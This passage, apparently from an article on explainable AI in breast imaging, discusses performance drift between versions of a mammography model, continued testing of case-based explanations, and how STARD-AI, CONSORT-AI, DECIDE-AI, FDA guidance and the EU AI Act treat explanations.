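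Drift, a change in the tool's performance over time, can happen because the patients or the X-ray machines change, or because the supplier updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial mammography tool. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%). The update looks like an improvement, but the same score can now represent a different risk. Before installing an update, a hospital should use stored cases with known outcomes to repeat the earlier checks of the estimates and the similar cases.

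A hospital could also keep testing the explanation after adopting it by hiding the similar cases for a random tenth of patients. Radiologists would still see the estimate for those patients, and the comparison would become more precise every year.

### What reporting standards and regulators require

Researchers can follow reporting standards without testing whether the explanation helps, because the standards cover what to disclose about a study, not how to design it.

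*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) has no item on explanations. Under the STARD-AI checklist, researchers should specify the intended user and the expertise required, describe any analysis of errors, and state whether the outputs are stored and auditable.

CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), adds 14 items to the general standard for reporting randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should name the algorithm version, describe how people interact with the AI, and analyse errors. The glossary lists heatmaps as a possible output, along with classifications and probabilities. A trial that follows the guidelines may describe the explanation as part of the product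 without measuring its separate effect.

DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues for early live studies, deliberately has no item on interpretability or user trust. Some of the experts consulted argued that an output's clinical value may not depend on whether people can interpret it, and there was no generally accepted way to measure either property. Vasey and colleagues still consider both important and call for research on how to measure them. Researchers testing a biopsy aid can partly avoid this problem by measuring whether the explanation changes biopsies and missed cancers, which doesn't require a scale of interpretability.

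American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. A tool like IAIA-BL is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. A program that looks up past cases from the radiologist's written findings might be exempt if it met the other conditions. One of these is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Case-based explanations might meet this condition.

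For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and its validation, along with relevant patient information. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to check that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance is non-binding and doesn't include a recommendation to prove that this review leads to better decisions. It also doesn't cover the requirements for software that counts as a device.

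The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also enable the people overseeing such a system to remain aware of automation bias. Neither provision requires developers to show that explanations improve decisions. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so developers need to check which ones already apply to their product.
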